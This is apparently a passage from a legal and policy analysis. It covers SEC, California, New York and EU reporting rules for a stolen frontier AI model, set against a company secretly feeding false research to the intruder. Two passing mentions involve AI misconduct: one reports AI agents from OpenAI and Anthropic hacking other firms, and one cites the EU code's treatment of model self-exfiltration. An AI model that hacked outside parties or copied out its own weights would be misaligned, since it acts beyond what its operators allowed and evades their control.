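Keeping an intruder in place depends on secrecy, but companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may have to disclose the intrusion. Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K requires them to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The rule covers Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft, but not a private developer that has never registered its shares.

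Theft of weights alone can meet this test, because the test doesn't require anyone to be injured. The theft of a flagship model would almost certainly be material to a company whose value depended on it, but less obviously to a company with many other businesses. Materiality is harder to judge when an intruder has read only some research notes.

The company has to describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely impact. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the form's contents include the discovery date and whether the incident is continuing. The company may leave out technical details of its response if disclosing them would impede that response. But an intruder who reads the news can learn from any honest filing that the company has found something.

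The Attorney General can delay the filing by deciding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days and be extended by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, it can be extended by up to another 60, but only on national security grounds. Any delay beyond those 120 days requires an exemption from the SEC. The Department of Justice (2023) stresses in its guidelines that the danger must come from the disclosure and not merely from the breach, and it predicts that companies can usually describe an incident in terms general enough to be safe.

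It is unclear whether a feeding operation would qualify for the delay. The guidelines cover disclosures that might reveal a confidential source and those that would hinder a government operation to disrupt hackers. Their examples of disruption are seizures and arrests, which end quickly. Feeding false research to a rival for a year is a different kind of operation, but the department alone decides what qualifies. It had used the delay "on a number of occasions" by June 2024, according to *Cybersecurity* (2024), a note for company lawyers on a Wall Street Journal report.

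A delay under Item 1.05 doesn't excuse misleading statements elsewhere. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC found that it had described hacking as a hypothetical risk when it knew of actual intrusions. Executives who know about the hidden breach also can't trade the company's shares. The SEC has since become less aggressive, and in November 2025 it dropped its case against SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. Banking associations have petitioned the SEC to withdraw the Item 1.05 requirement.

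### Laws written for AI developers

Under the new AI laws in California and New York, the theft of a frontier model does not by itself have to be reported.

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A California Assembly analysis shows that this limit was deliberate, since amendments to the bill had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

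New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The condition of death or bodily injury is the same. The original act, as quoted by Mondaq, had a looser condition. Under it, unauthorised access to weights could count if it suggested a risk of critical harm. The penalty for failing to report is now up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

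A doctored model could trigger both laws. If a rival releases a stolen model and its planted flaw injures a patient, the theft has arguably resulted in bodily injury. The developer would then have to report an incident it helped cause. Neither law's reporting section lets federal agents postpone the report. But both states keep these reports out of public records, so a developer can comply without telling the intruder.

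Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights. If it claims there that it promptly removes intruders while it is feeding false material to one, the claim may be illegal, so saying nothing about removal is much safer. The developer can redact details to protect cybersecurity or national security, but it must describe the redaction as far as those concerns allow.

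In the European Union, theft alone is more likely to require a report. The AI Act itself requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) gives the definition, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but does not list stolen weights.

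The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, fills part of that gap. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", to the EU's AI Office. Its glossary defines exfiltration to include access or transfer by an unauthorised person, so a spy's theft seems to count even if nobody is hurt. The wording fits theft awkwardly, because the five days start when the company learns that its model's involvement led to the breach, and a stolen model is involved only as the thing taken.

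The EU AI Act may not cover the most valuable weights, because it excludes models used for research before they go on the market (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act covers incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked other firms. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the European Commission may open formal investigations of both companies this month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Those cases could clarify what obligations a company has to the Commission after a theft.

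### From discovery to disclosure

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 (day 0), a listed American developer that has signed the EU code discovers that a foreign service has copied the weights of a model already on sale in Europe. Nobody has been hurt. On Thursday (day 3), the company decides that the theft is material, and FBI agents ask it to say nothing while they prepare a deception.

| Rule | Event that starts the clock | Deadline | Running here? | Who can postpone it |
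|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | The company decides that the breach is material | Four business days, so day 9 | Yes | The US Attorney General |
| California SB 53 | The company discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | No, because nobody has been injured | No official named |
| New York RAISE Act | The company decides, or has reason to believe, that such an incident occurred | 72 hours | No, for the same reason | No official named |
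| EU Code of Practice | The company learns of its model's involvement | Five days, so day 5 | Probably | No official named, but it allows for "exceptional circumstances" |

The agents' request doesn't extend any of these deadlines. According to the law firm Skadden (2023), a company still waiting for the Attorney General's decision must file on time. The company therefore has until Wednesday 10 March, day 9, to get an answer. It should have called the FBI on day 0, since the Justice Department advises companies to call even before they have decided whether a breach is material.

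If the Attorney General agrees, the first delay can run to day 39, the second to day 69 and the third to day 129 (8 July). That is long enough to catch a courier or trace a server, but probably too short for a rival to adopt a false training method, build a large model with it and discover that it has failed. The deception would then need an SEC exemption or have to keep working after a public filing.

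The European report is due on day 5, four days before the American filing, and the Attorney General has no power over it. In the first report, the company must describe what it has done or intends to do about the incident. The code allows redactions needed to comply with other EU law but does not mention secrecy imposed by the United States. The company could plead exceptional circumstances, which the code does not define, or tell a foreign regulator about an American intelligence operation. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must also send an update at least every four weeks.

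More reporting deadlines apply if the intruder has also taken customers' personal data. EU privacy law generally gives a company 72 hours to tell a regulator. Many American states require notice to the people affected but let the police ask for a delay.

### Who must know, and who can end it

The fewer people who know about an operation, the more likely it is to stay secret. If each of them has a 2% chance per month of revealing it, independently of the others, the chance of exposure over four months is about 33% with five people and 62% with twelve.

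At least six people probably need to know about the operation, not counting whoever writes the false memos. The chief executive and the head of security have to know, and so does the general counsel, because lawyers have to judge every reporting deadline. Whoever signs the company's securities filings needs to know enough not to sign a false one. Someone in research must be able to stop colleagues from using the doctored material. The board should have at least one informed member who can question the executives.

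The EU code is a useful model for that oversight. Under the code, companies should assign supervision of serious risks to a board committee or an independent body, and an executive who does not also run research or products should monitor those risks. The person judging whether a deception has become too dangerous should have similar independence from the team running it. The code's signs of a healthy company include not retaliating against employees who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. California's law also protects some whistleblowers, so a deception team cannot lawfully rely on confidentiality agreements to silence every such employee.

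Hiding a breach from officials can be a crime. Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, was convicted in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation after he concealed a breach from the Federal Trade Commission. He had paid the hackers and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. A company that tells one agency about an intruder is still not entitled to mislead another.

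Oversight is harder when a government agency runs the operation, because the agency may classify it. Directors without security clearances could then be responsible for a risk that nobody is allowed to describe to them. Before it agrees, the company should insist that at least one director and one of its own lawyers receive clearance.

The company normally keeps the power to evict the intruder because it owns the network. When a federal agency proposes to delay a securities filing, the Justice Department's guidelines require the company's agreement. The company should give one named person authority to cut off the intruder at once, without asking the agents, if the intruder moves towards real weights or an employee starts using a false result. The operation should also end automatically every 30 days unless the informed director renews it.

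Evicting the intruder does not recover a doctored model that has left the network. Before anyone plants one, the company and the agency need to agree on who may warn the people who come to rely on it, because an employee who revealed a classified flaw could face prosecution. If the agency will not agree to any warning, the company should refuse to take part.
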